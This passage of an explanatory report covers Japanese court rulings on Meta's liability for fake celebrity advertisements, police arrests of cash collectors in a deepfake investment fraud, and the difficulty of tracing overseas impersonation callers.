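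The court found that the advertisements violated his publicity rights, which protect the commercial value of a celebrity's name and image, but it did not find Meta liable for them. The presiding judge said Meta "is merely a platform operator", as quoted in Jiji Press' *Tokyo Court Dismisses Suit against Meta over Fake Ads* (2026).

According to the legal news site Bengoshi Dotcom News' *前澤友作さん、メタ社への1円訴訟で敗訴…フェイスブック詐欺広告のパブリシティ権侵害は認定* ("Yusaku Maezawa loses ¥1 lawsuit against Meta"), the court accepted that leaving an illegal post online can be unlawful in some circumstances. Maezawa's notice to Meta fell short because it did not identify particular advertisements or where they appeared, and he had sent it before they were published. The court found no evidence that Meta could have recognized the advertisements immediately. It saw a strong need to prevent such advertisements, but it also refused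 the injunction because Meta had stopped about a tenth of them within a day and nearly all within two.

Maezawa objected to that last point. J-CAST News' *前澤友作氏「2日以内に消せばいいではさすがに無理」 詐欺広告めぐるメタ訴訟、実損への賠償責任を主張* (2026) ("Maezawa: 'Deleting them within two days can't be enough'") reported his argument that many people will see an advertisement in two days, some will lose money, and platforms should have to pay part of the damage. He has a point, since quick removal limits how long each advertisement runs but doesn't stop a fraudster from posting another.

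A month earlier, on 15 October, the Yokohama District Court had dismissed a separate damages suit against Meta over fake celebrity advertisements, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Yokohama court dismisses suit against Meta over fake ads* (2026). District court rulings do not bind other courts, but two defeats will discourage similar suits. The Japan Fact-check Center concluded in *SNS上で広がる詐欺、自衛しかない？* (2026) ("Fraud spreading on social media: is self-defense the only option?") that unless platforms do more, people can only reduce the harm by protecting themselves.

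Koizumi would have had an even weaker case against Tencent, because it only carried private calls and could hardly have known about them until somebody complained, whereas Meta sold the advertising space and reviewed the advertisements. The ruling suggests that a report giving the exact WeChat ID and the time of the call is much harder for a company to ignore than a general warning that impostors are using its service.

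| Measure | What it covers | Effect on the Koizumi calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and attempted fraud law | Any method of deception | Applies if the callers were after money |
| Account-freeze law | Bank transfers to accounts in Japan | Helps only a victim who paid this way |
| Platform law and request of January 2026 | Public posts | None |
| Election-law amendments of June 2026 | False information on social media | None |
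| Joint request of August 2026 | Advertisements on five companies' services | None |
| Maezawa ruling of November 2026 | Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | None directly |

### Whom investigators can reach

On 13 July 2026 police arrested two Taiwan-born suspects over a fraud in which a woman in her eighties lost ¥17 million the year before. The criminals had shown her deepfake videos in which well-known people appeared to endorse an investment. News On Japan's *AI Celebrity Deepfake Scam Suspects Arrested*, based on a Japanese television report, describes the two as alleged cash collectors. Both deny the allegations and told investigators they could not remember anything about the case.

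Neither is accused of making the videos. Someone else, who was not among those arrested, sent them instructions through social media. This person described the victim as about 85 and apparently carrying a lot of money, reminded them to erase "the recording device", and asked how much they had received.

Police could reach the suspects because somebody had to come to Japan to take the cash. A collector can leave fingerprints, appear on security cameras and carry a phone full of messages. The person giving the orders and whoever made the videos can stay abroad. According to the Cabinet Secretariat slide, it is difficult to take investigations further because the groups have bases overseas, use highly anonymous messaging apps and register accounts with hard-to-trace foreign phone numbers. Japan has started an arrangement with some overseas companies for faster access to user data, and the government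 is considering a law that would let police quickly read messages on criminals' devices.

The Koizumi callers may have left fewer traces. If they worked from abroad and never took a payment, the main lead would be the WeChat accounts. Japanese police would have to ask Tencent for the registration details, or go through the authorities in another country. Japan and China have had a treaty on mutual assistance in criminal cases since 2008, but such requests are slow, and the details might not identify the callers if they registered with a stolen or borrowed phone number. A payment to a Japanese bank account would give police a stronger lead, because the account has a registered holder, even if that person only sold it to the gang.
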